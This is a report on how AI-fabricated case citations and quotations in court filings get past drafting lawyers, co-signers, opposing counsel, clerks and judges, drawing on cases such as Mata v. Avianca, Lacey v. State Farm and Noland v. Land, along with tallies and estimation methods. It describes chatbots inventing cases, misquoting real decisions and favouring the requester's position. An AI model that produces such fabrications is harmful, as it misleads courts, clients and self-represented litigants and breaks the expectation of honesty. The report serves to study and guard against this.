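# How AI Fabrications Get Past Lawyers, Clerks and Judges, and What Other Review Chains Show

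## What checks stand between a lawyer's draft and a court's decision?

Generative AI systems sometimes invent court cases, quotations, holdings or facts and present them as real. Lawyers and engineers more often call these fabrications hallucinations. Lawyers and people who represent themselves have been putting them into court papers since at least 2023. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, identified more than 1,000 such filings in the United States. American courts generally have no separate office that verifies what the parties file. They depend on a series of people who handle each document mostly for other reasons: the drafter's colleagues, the lawyers on the other side, the judge's staff, the judge and, if the loser appeals, a higher court.

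Citations matter so much in common-law countries, such as the United States, England and Canada, because judges' past decisions are a source of law there alongside statutes. A court that settles a legal question sets a precedent, and the courts below it must answer the same question the same way. Decisions from elsewhere are only persuasive, meaning that a judge may follow them if the reasoning seems good. Written legal argument therefore consists largely of propositions, each with a citation to the decision that supports it. For example, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217 (1996)" refers to a decision that begins on page 217 of volume 516 of the US Supreme Court's official reports. The part of a decision that binds later courts is its holding, the point of law that the court had to decide to resolve the case.

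An invented case therefore amounts to invented law. Suppose no statute says whether a deadline for suing pauses when the defendant goes bankrupt. A lawyer who cites an appeal court's decision that it does pause is telling the trial judge that the question is settled. If the decision does not exist, a judge who trusts the citation will apply a rule that no court or legislature ever made. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, wrote that under the procedural rules a fake opinion is not "existing law" and gives no ground for changing existing law either.

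Language models write citations the way they write everything else, by producing a likely continuation of the words so far. Case citations follow a rigid pattern, so a model can produce plausible parties, a court and a volume number for a decision that doesn't exist. Asking for cases that support one side often makes this worse, because the model will usually supply some. *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), a New York State Bar Association article, notes that invented cases tend to favour the person asking, perhaps because models more readily give a wrong answer than respond that they don't know. Newer models have not reliably fixed the problem. When Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, the share of bad citations fell from around 25% in the earliest version to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

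### One motion, from draft to appeal

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case without a trial, arguing that Mata had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims against international airlines. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls his lawyers' reply the first high-profile instance of invented legal authority in a brief.

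The drafter, Steven Schwartz, worked mainly in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the treaty deadline, and then asked for cases. His formal duty came from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs, files or later relies on a court paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious case for changing it, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A separate duty of candour, Rule 3.3 of New York's rules of professional conduct, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law or leave an earlier one uncorrected. A lawyer who believes an invented case is real can therefore breach Rule 3.3 only after learning the truth, whereas Rule 11 applies from the moment of filing.

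Neither rule says explicitly that the drafter must open every case, but courts have. The bluntest statement came from the California Court of Appeal in *Noland v. Land* (2025), which warned that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The lawyer in that case had instead used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then checked it by running it through three other AI systems, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*.

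The next check is the lawyer who signs the filing. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court in Manhattan, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply. LoDuca read it for style, "basically looking for a flow", and did not open any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. Castel held that signing without any inquiry was bad faith, whereas an inadequate inquiry might have been merely unreasonable.

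A colleague who signs a filing is often a supervisor, and Rule 5.1 of New York's conduct rules requires supervisors and firms to make reasonable efforts to keep other lawyers in the firm within ethical standards. In a 2026 New York case that NYSBA describes, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, the senior lawyer explained that he did not know how to use AI. The judge fined him and the junior author $1,000 each and made the firm pay $8,000 of the other side's costs. Similar responsibility can fall on local counsel, the locally admitted lawyer whom an out-of-state lawyer usually needs as a partner. An Oregon federal court ordered two sets of lawyers to pay $95,000 in legal fees over fake citations, with local counsel responsible for 15%. Courts clearly expect a second lawyer to be a real check. It is much less clear how often such lawyers look anything up, and LoDuca's reading for grammar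 may not be unusual.

Opposing counsel is the first reader with a reason to distrust the document. Avianca's lawyers tried to find the cases so they could answer them. Their five-page response listed seven "decisions" they could not locate and said the few real ones did not support Mata's argument. Rule 11 did not require them to check, because it covers only what a party itself presents to the court. It does let opposing counsel serve a request for sanctions, which gives the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. Lawyers check their opponents' citations mostly because discrediting one helps them win.

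Courts have not settled whether lawyers also have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. In *Noland* the opponents answered the appeal's arguments without noticing the fabrications, and apparently learned of them only from the court's show-cause order, which required the filing lawyer to explain why he should not be penalized. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay the opponents' legal fees. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may be the first decision to touch on such a duty. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) reads it as making detection best practice and "financial self-defense". That reading goes somewhat beyond the opinion, which also noted that the opponents had never documented their fees. A federal trial court in Mississippi went further in *Billups v. Louisville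 Municipal School District*. NYSBA reports that the court found opposing counsel should have raised the problem, and told all parties to be diligent in flagging AI misuse from then on.

The papers then reach chambers, the judge's own office, where law clerks do much of the reading. Clerks are typically recent law graduates who research and draft for one judge. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' education agency, says adequate research includes checking the authorities in the lawyers' briefs for relevance and accuracy and searching independently for precedents the lawyers overlooked. It also tells clerks to read opinions in full and to run useful cases through a citator, a service that shows whether a decision is still good law. Any of these steps should expose a case that does not exist.

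Sheppard's *Writing for the Court* (2018) lists checking litigants' citations among clerks' common tasks but stresses that each judge decides what clerks do. IMLA's *Adopt a Consistent Cite-Checking Approach* (2014), advice from an association of local government lawyers, says that clerks and opposing counsel "routinely check citations in briefs". Both sources describe professional custom before ChatGPT existed, and neither is based on a count of the citations anyone checked. The Federal Judicial Center accepts that research for a bench memo, an internal briefing for the judge, will be shallower than research for an opinion.

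The judge is responsible for the result. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and the Center's guidance lets them delegate as much of the writing as they like, but not the decision. One judge quoted in the handbook said, "The commission from the President issues to me, not my law clerk". Judges also have powers that nobody earlier in the chain has. After Avianca's response, Castel's court ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts that Schwartz had compiled. The main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the docket number of an unrelated case, cited other cases that did not exist, and gave a confused account of the plaintiff's story. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* himself and could not find it, but did not disclose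 this.

The lawyers admitted the truth only in late May, almost three months after filing. In June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He attached *Varghese* to his decision as an exhibit, and the main legal databases at first absorbed it as ordinary case text. He also remarked that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth when Avianca first objected. The chain of checks worked in *Mata*, because the first outsider to look caught what two lawyers on one side had let through.

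An appeal court is the last check, but it acts only if somebody appeals, and it mostly addresses the errors that the parties raise. It usually decides pure questions of law afresh, which gives its judges and clerks a reason to read the precedents themselves. The fabrications in *Noland* came to light this way, although they first appeared in the appeal briefs, so no lower court had seen them. The California Court of Appeal said that it was not there to serve as anyone's "backup appellate counsel", and complained of the excessive time it had spent trying to track down invented authority.

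### Five kinds of citation error

In the *Noland* opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations were fabricated, but most of the cases they were attributed to were real. A reviewer who only looked up the case names would have found few problems. A full check, which lawyers call a cite-check, involves looking up each source to confirm that it exists, that the quotation is exact and that the source supports the point. Liu and colleagues used court filings to develop a taxonomy of errors that shows how much of this checking each kind requires.

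A **non-existent case** is the crudest kind of fabrication. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A reviewer who searches for such a case will find nothing, but an empty search doesn't prove that a case is fake. Schwartz testified that he thought his missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. The Princeton researchers' test material contained 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a large free database. A careful reviewer therefore needs to check a second source, often a paid one.

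A citation has a **mismatched name** when its reference number belongs to a different case. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc." with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A reviewer can catch this with one lookup if they compare the names.

A **wrong page** is an error in the pinpoint reference, or pincite, such as citing page 511 of a decision when the passage is on page 514. (The researchers constructed this example; their example from a real filing concerns a lawyer who gave no page at all.) Checking a pincite requires the page breaks of the printed reports, which come from commercial publishers and are often missing from free copies. The lawyer may still have stated the law correctly, but every other check takes longer because the reader must search the whole opinion for the passage.

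A **misquotation** attributes words to a decision that does not contain them. A plaintiff suing the games company Take-Two quoted a sentence about courts' power to police themselves from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court case that does not contain the sentence. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the opinion and search for the exact words.

**Misrepresented content** takes a human reader the most work to catch. A defence lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation suit wrote that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasised the need to prove the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision exists but contains nothing of the sort. A search for a name or phrase won't reveal this kind of error, so somebody has to read the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim. When the answer is less clear, two competent lawyers may disagree. A citation to a real case that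 does not support the claim it is cited for is a misattributed citation, and lawyers were producing those long before they had AI.

The labour adds up quickly. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected ran to 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

### When a party has no lawyer

Self-represented litigants, whom US courts call pro se, account for about 60% of the American cases in the best-known public database of AI fabrications, according to UNC Law Library. Their drafts miss the early checks because they have no supervising lawyer, local counsel or firm with a reputation at stake. The conduct rules on candour and supervision apply only to lawyers, but Rule 11 expressly covers an "unrepresented party". NYSBA also cites a 2026 New York appeal decision, *Matter of Julien v. Arthur*, that treats unverified AI use in a false brief as punishable even when the author has no lawyer.

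This duty can be hard to meet. Many of these litigants do not know that AI systems invent cases, and those who do may have no good way to check. The official federal records system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free national service, CanLII, covers judgments from all the country's courts and has almost all of those issued after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore remark that checking whether an AI-supplied case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII", but an American judge cannot fairly assume that litigants can check so easily.

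Later readers have to catch any false citations the filer misses. If the other side has a lawyer, that lawyer is the first professional to see the citations, and the client pays for the time spent checking them. If neither side has a lawyer, as in many family disputes, nobody with legal training reads the citations before they reach the judge's chambers.

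## How many fabrications get through, and how would anyone know?

Nobody knows how many AI fabrications have passed through the courts unnoticed. The published figures include only those that a reader caught and a court then wrote about. They can still help show who files invented cases and whether the problem is growing, but only if readers consider how each list gets its entries.

### What the lists contain

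The best-known list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases from around the world in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags court documents. An entry normally requires a decision in which the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on fabricated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes a few exceptions at his discretion. He warns that the database does not track the "(necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations".

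About two thirds of the entries are American. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, found 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 in the database on 10 October. The share is high partly because court information is easier to get in the US, which Charlotin told Robert is why his American coverage is strong.

Other countries have their own tallies, with different rules. The British one, which the barrister Matthew Lee describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), counts confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents together. National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) reports a Canadian count of decisions in which courts flagged non-existent cases, whether or not AI produced them. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 74% of those decisions. UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law &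 Fallout* (2025) reviewed Australian cases up to September 2025.

| Country | Tally | Self-represented share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 cases, October 2026 | about 60% (in June 2026) | Vaquill; UNC Law Library |
| United Kingdom | 100 entries, October 2026 | 64% | Lee |
| Canada | 138 decisions, January 2024 to mid-April 2026 | 82% | National |
| Australia | cases from January 2023 to September 2025 | 78% | UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession |

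Lawyers account for about 40% of the American cases but 18% of the British entries, with another 18% mixed or unclear. A newer Canadian count by Law360 Canada (2026) reached 177 decisions by June 2026, of which 151 involved non-existent cases and 26 involved other misuse of AI.

Self-represented litigants clearly account for a larger share of these lists than of court cases. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal court records, found that they brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-run level of about 11%. The comparison is loose because the American tally also includes state courts. Nor does the gap show that they are that much more careless than lawyers, because a law firm that learns of a fake citation can use Rule 11's 21-day period to withdraw the filing, perhaps before any judge has written about it. Lee cautions that the British percentages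 describe a collection of incidents and do not establish comparative rates of error.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. It is also hard to tell whether this figure is surprising without knowing how much litigation such firms handle.

### How often the models invent cases

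Researchers have also measured how often the software produces bad citations. In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, Liu and colleagues took real filings that contained fabrications and reconstructed requests that might have produced them. One request describes a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that the plaintiff pay the court fees. The researchers gave the requests to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if its reference number belonged to a case with another name.

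A difference as large as the one between the best GPT-4o release (1.23%) and GPT-5.1 (6.57%) would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.001). Both rates are lower bounds, because the test did not count misquotations or real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. Newer models also included more citations per document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

A small error rate per citation adds up over a document. If citations failed independently, a brief with ten unchecked citations would contain at least one bad one about 12% of the time at GPT-4o's best rate, and about 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make both figures somewhat too high.

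The experiment covers only unedited output from free models. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, limits its claim about stalled progress to free and low-cost services. Most self-represented litigants can afford only those, so the result still matters. But OpenAI has since released its stronger GPT-6 series, and a test that ended with a free model from late 2025 is a poor guide to the models that lawyers with paid subscriptions were using a year later.

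### Are there fewer cases now?

Liu and colleagues concluded in mid-2026 that fabricated filings were increasing from year to year and that the problem was not correcting itself. In OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (April 2026), Charlotin said the rate was still rising and described a recent day with ten cases from ten courts. By November, his quarterly counts were falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

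These findings conflict less than they seem to. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for all earlier years combined. The number of cases could therefore have risen sharply from year to year and still have fallen within 2026. The Princeton chart plots a running total, which cannot go down, and it includes Charlotin's data, so it is not independent evidence of growth.

The counts for recent quarters may still rise, because cases reach the database late. A court takes time to respond to a filing (almost four months in *Mata*), and Charlotin then takes time to find the decision. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, but only 117 of all its cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. The third quarter is only 59 cases short of the second, so the decline between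 those two quarters could still disappear.

The fourth quarter is harder to explain by delay alone. At its pace up to 23 November, it would finish with about 200 cases, and late additions would have to nearly double that to reach the third quarter's total. The database's growth rate is a rough cross-check that doesn't depend on decision dates. The database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May to 2,184 on 10 October, or about five a day, and then by about three and a half a day until late November. This rate depends on how much time Charlotin spends searching, but there has probably been a real fall in reported cases since the summer, though its size is still uncertain.

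The fall may not extend beyond his mostly American data. The Canadian count rose from 7 decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 51 by mid-April 2026. Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but he writes that he "was proved wrong".

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. The growing use of AI supports his explanation, because it should have led to more cases if the error rate had stayed the same. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

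The decline could also mean that subtler errors are replacing fake citations, as the trade paper *Texas Lawyer* suggested in the headline of its 16 November report on the decline. If a newer model cites real cases but misstates what they decided, a reviewer who only checks that the cases exist will find nothing wrong. The number of caught errors would then fall even if the total number of errors did not.

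Courts have noticed subtler errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. The Canadian legal magazine Slaw discusses 28 decisions about a harder problem than invented citations, 20 of them from tribunals, which are less formal than courts. This evidence shows that such errors occur, but not that they are becoming more common. Charlotin's database labels the kinds of error in each case, so a researcher could use it to test whether the mix of detected errors has shifted, but not to count the misstated holdings that nobody caught.

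### How a fabrication stays off the lists

A fabrication can go unrecorded because nobody notices it, or even after somebody does. The opponent may point it out privately and the filer may withdraw the paper. A judge may ignore the citation and decide the case on other grounds. Slaw describes tribunal members with heavy caseloads who sometimes rule on the sound arguments and set the rest aside. In 60 of Law360 Canada's 177 decisions, the judge or tribunal member identified the problem but imposed no consequence. Others who noticed a fabrication may well have left it out of their decisions.

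Even a written decision can be missing from lists of these cases. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's American cases with the decisions that the two main commercial databases had flagged for suspect citations. Charlotin had 1,058, Lexis 889 and Westlaw 797. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152. Some of the difference may come from the databases' rules about what deserves a warning, but none of the three lists is likely to be complete.

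There is very little data on who caught the recorded fabrications. Charlotin's table has columns for the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but none for who noticed the error. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases came to light through opposing counsel, the court's own investigation or both, but she gives no breakdown. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports only that opponents often point out fake cases and that judges sometimes discover them. One federal judge in Texas, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, urged lawyers to flag more citation errors because of the risk that they will "persist undetected".

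### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If two people check the same documents separately, the overlap between the fabrications they find can indicate how many they both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose opposing counsel finds n1 fabrications in a set of briefs, chambers finds n2, and m of these are the same. Chambers has then found m of the n1 fabrications on counsel's list. If chambers is as good at finding those as it is at finding any others, the same share should hold for the unknown total N, so that m / n1 = n2 / N. Rearranging gives:

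N = n1 × n2 / m

In a hypothetical example, counsel finds 60 fabrications and chambers finds 40, with 30 found by both. Chambers found half of the 60 that counsel found, so its 40 should be about half of all the fabrications, which makes the total about 80. Together they found 70 different fabrications (60 + 40 − 30), so about 10 got past both.

The weak point is the assumption that chambers is equally likely to find a fabrication whether or not counsel found it. In practice, some errors are harder than others for every reviewer to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 50 are invented cases and 50 are misstated holdings. Working independently, counsel and chambers each find 80% of the invented cases and 20% of the misstated holdings.

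| Kind of error | Actual number | Counsel finds | Chambers finds | Both find | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Misstated holding | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Counsel and chambers found 66 different errors, so by this estimate they missed about 8, when they actually missed 34. The easy errors inflate the overlap and make both reviewers look more thorough than they are. Estimating each kind of error separately would correct the estimate in this example, but real errors also vary in difficulty within each kind.

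Court procedure adds another difficulty because chambers usually reads the opponent's objections before or during its own check. If, in the first example, chambers simply confirmed all 60 of counsel's finds and added the 10 that only chambers would have found, its total would be 70 and the overlap would be 60. The formula would then give 60 × 70 / 60 = 70, implying that nothing was missed. For a usable estimate, a court would need its clerks to check a sample of briefs and list what they found before seeing any objections. The same method could estimate how many decisions are missing from Charlotin's, Lexis's and Westlaw's lists, but UNC Law Library's comparison gives only their totals, not their overlap. Such an estimate would probably also be too low, since a prominent decision is likely to appear on all three.

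### Few cases, or few caught?

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He has built an automated citation checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the number. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, estimates that there has been about one documented case for every 41,000 American court cases since 2023. Clio adds that some fabrications get past both the opponent and the court, and that its denominator includes filings written without AI.

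The known cases are only those in which somebody got caught and the court reported it, which UNC Law Library finds "somewhat chilling". National likewise calls its Canadian figure the start of the count. Courtready (2026), a Canadian organisation that has also counted such decisions and developed its own citation checker, describes its total as a floor.

Both views fit the data because they concern different quantities. Recorded cases are a small share of all litigation, but judging how well the courts' checks work requires knowing how many fabrications reach them and what share they catch. To estimate that, one would first need to know how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate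 required careful calibration because one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

If a third of all American cases since 2023 had involved AI drafting, which is surely too high for the earlier years, Clio's figure would be one documented case in roughly 14,000. That is still a tiny fraction of what the Princeton error rates would produce if people filed ten-citation briefs straight from a free chatbot. Much of the gap must have innocent causes. Complaints mostly set out facts and cite few cases, many people use AI only to polish their writing, and some check the citations. Undetected fabrications could account for the rest, but nobody has measured how many there are.

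Charlotin's view is most convincing for wholly invented cases in disputes with lawyers on both sides, because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up each case and can expose a fake with a simple search. It is much less convincing for misstated holdings, and for disputes where the other side has no lawyer or never responds.

Measuring how many fabrications go undetected would mean checking documents that nobody has complained about. Canadian Lawyer's *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* describes how Courtready did something like this with judges' own decisions. Courtready indexed every decision that Canada's Federal Court published between January 2025 and August 2026, and used software to compare the name of each cited case with the reference number beside it. Its staff then read both the decision and the case that the number led to.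 An inaccurate citation may be an ordinary typing error, and Liu and colleagues' automatic checker also found more than ten inaccurate citations in appeal briefs from before ChatGPT. Checking a random sample of parties' filings in the same way would give the first real estimate of how many fake cases get through. It would still miss citations where the name and number match but the filer misstated the holding.

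## Why do the lawyers on both sides miss them?

When a court finds an invented case in a filing, it usually makes the lawyers who filed it explain how it got there, sometimes under oath. Those explanations are the best evidence of what happens inside a law firm before it files a fabrication. Opposing lawyers rarely have to explain why they missed it, so we mostly have to infer their reasons.

### An outline that nobody checked

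The most detailed record comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in Los Angeles. Jacquelyn Lacey accused her insurer of denying her family's claim in bad faith. Her lawyers wanted to see internal notes that State Farm was withholding as privileged, meaning protected as confidential legal communications. In January 2025 the court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as a special master to handle the dispute on the judge's behalf. His sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn declarations, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) filed together, show what happened to the brief almost hour by hour.

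On 7 April 2025 Wilner asked both sides for a short extra brief, due at noon a week later. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for another trial due to start the same day. To save time he compiled an outline with the help of CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and Google's general-purpose Gemini. He emailed it to K&L Gates on 9 April without mentioning the AI tools.

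An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. A partner there sent comments on the Saturday, and on the Sunday Copeland approved the revisions and said his firm would finalise and file the brief. All three lawyers later described what they had done and assumed.

| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Ellis George | Wrote the outline, approved the final draft | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
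| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the brief, verified only the cases he had found himself | Copeland's citations had already been through a cite-check |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Gave high-level comments | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

Copeland knew that some citations came from AI but didn't tell the associate, who wasn't checking them and didn't tell Copeland that. If either had told the other, someone would probably have checked the citations. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, but that rule covered only its own lawyers' use of AI, not text they received from another firm.

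Wilner found the brief persuasive and looked up some of the decisions it cited on Westlaw. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate*, which supposedly held that an insurer may not use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Another case was real but did not contain the long passage the brief quoted from it. He later wrote that he had come close to "including those bogus materials in a judicial order". State Farm's lawyers could not have warned him in a brief, because both sides filed at the same time and he had not allowed replies.

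At about four that afternoon, Wilner emailed Lacey's lawyers about the two citations. Two hours later they filed a new version without them, and the associate wrote that the references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen other errors. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had been confident Wilner had found the whole problem. Two bad citations in a ten-page brief were a good reason to doubt the others, but the lawyers fixed only what Wilner had pointed out. Wilner considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part of the affair.

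By his count, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyers checked every citation only after he issued a show-cause order. Even then, their checks were not fully independent. All three declarations offer *Boone v. Vanliner* as a real case to replace *Booth*, and they all place it in volume 9 of the Ohio reports instead of volume 91. Copeland did say that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'.

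Wilner threw out the briefs and refused Lacey the documents she wanted. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, and called the episode a "collective debacle".

Personal trust played a large part. The K&L Gates partner had worked with Copeland for years and declared his "utmost faith" in him, and the associate had once worked at Copeland's firm. In *Mata*, LoDuca had trusted Schwartz in much the same way. Such trust used to be better founded, because a careful lawyer seldom noted down a case without having found it somewhere. A citation in a good colleague's notes was therefore decent evidence that the case existed. If the colleague has copied the citation from an AI tool, his reputation is no longer evidence that the case exists, and the citation looks the same as one for a case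 he has read.

The brand of the tool can mislead in a similar way. Copeland had learned about CoCounsel at a firm training session and believed that his notes reflected current law. This may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. He could not say which tool had produced the errors, or whether he had introduced some himself. NYSBA cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses from legal research platforms.

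### Written policies and borrowed signatures

Firms have tried to replace this kind of trust with rules. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, had strict ones when it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026 for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, one of its partners, admitted in a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), that the motion contained AI fabrications. According to the letter, the firm's lawyers get access to AI tools only after two training modules, which instruct them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also requires them to check every AI-supplied citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion had not followed these policies.

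The firm had a second safeguard, a general review of legal citations that did not depend on anyone admitting to AI use. That review missed the fabrications and some ordinary human mistakes. Dietderich listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many were small, such as a real case with the wrong volume, page and year. He did not explain who had carried out the review or how, so the reviewers may have skipped the check or done it and missed the errors.

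Dietderich wrote in the letter that the firm tracks whether each lawyer has completed the training, but he mentioned no similar record of whether anyone had opened the cases in a particular filing. This may help explain the failure, because a firm with only training records can be sure that its lawyers know the rule but can't tell whether they followed it under deadline.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed fabrications, which is unusual. Judge Sharion Aycock's *Sanctions Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2026) describes how it happened. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who also signed them. Two of the city's briefs cited a total of four non-existent cases, and Withers's answer to one of those briefs cited two more.

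The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research software. She did not verify it, even though by her first account the software was not designed to cover Mississippi. Withers's lead lawyer practised alone and had no such policy. She had been drafting with an AI program for about six months and told the court she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, the lawyer filed two more papers containing fabrications in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

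The local lawyers might have caught the errors, and the court's rules made them responsible for the conduct of the case. Withers's local lawyer had discussed the drafts with her co-counsel but had not checked the citations. The city's local lawyer had not seen the briefs. He had previously let his co-counsel add his signature to filings he had not read, and she did so again. The court's electronic system notified him of the filings, but he did not open them. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

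Two signatures on a brief suggest to a judge that two people each made a reasonable inquiry. In *Withers*, neither signer had made one, and one person had supplied both signatures on the city's briefs. If each signer relies on the one before, extra signatures add much less protection than a judge would expect.

Aycock fined the two lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case and barred the lead lawyers from the district for two years. The March 2026 trial did not take place, and both parties had to look for new lawyers. She penalized the lawyers only for what they had filed themselves. The court had found both sides' fabrications while reading the briefs, and Aycock did not mention either side warning it about the other's. A lawyer who does not open the cases cited in her own brief is unlikely to open those in her opponent's.

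### What opposing counsel let through

Carelessness of that sort doesn't explain *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal with 21 fabricated quotations, because opposing counsel had a personal reason to check the citations. Sylvia Noland's brief accused the defendants' lawyer, Michael Yadegari, of making false claims about a road accident to get the trial postponed. It compared him to a lawyer whom a court had supposedly punished for something similar in *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*. The California Court of Appeal concluded that *Goldstine* appears to be invented, but Yadegari's side had answered the appeal without pointing this out.

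The defendants' lawyers probably missed the fabrications because they could win without looking up the cases Noland cited. Her main argument was that the trial judge should not have considered a second request for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. Her brief quoted a passage on this point from *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real case that never mentions summary judgment. But California's highest court had already decided in *Le Francois v. Goel* that judges may reconsider such requests. Because that decision was binding, the defendants' lawyers had little to gain from showing that Noland's weaker authorities were also bad. The trial judge had also rejected the accusation about the accident, and appeal courts seldom overturn such findings.

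Missing the fabrications still hurt the defendants. The appeal court refused to make Noland's lawyer pay their legal fees, and it said that fabrication on this scale would have justified dismissing the appeal outright. It decided the legal arguments instead, partly because the defendants had already answered them and partly because Noland herself seemed not to know what her lawyer had done.

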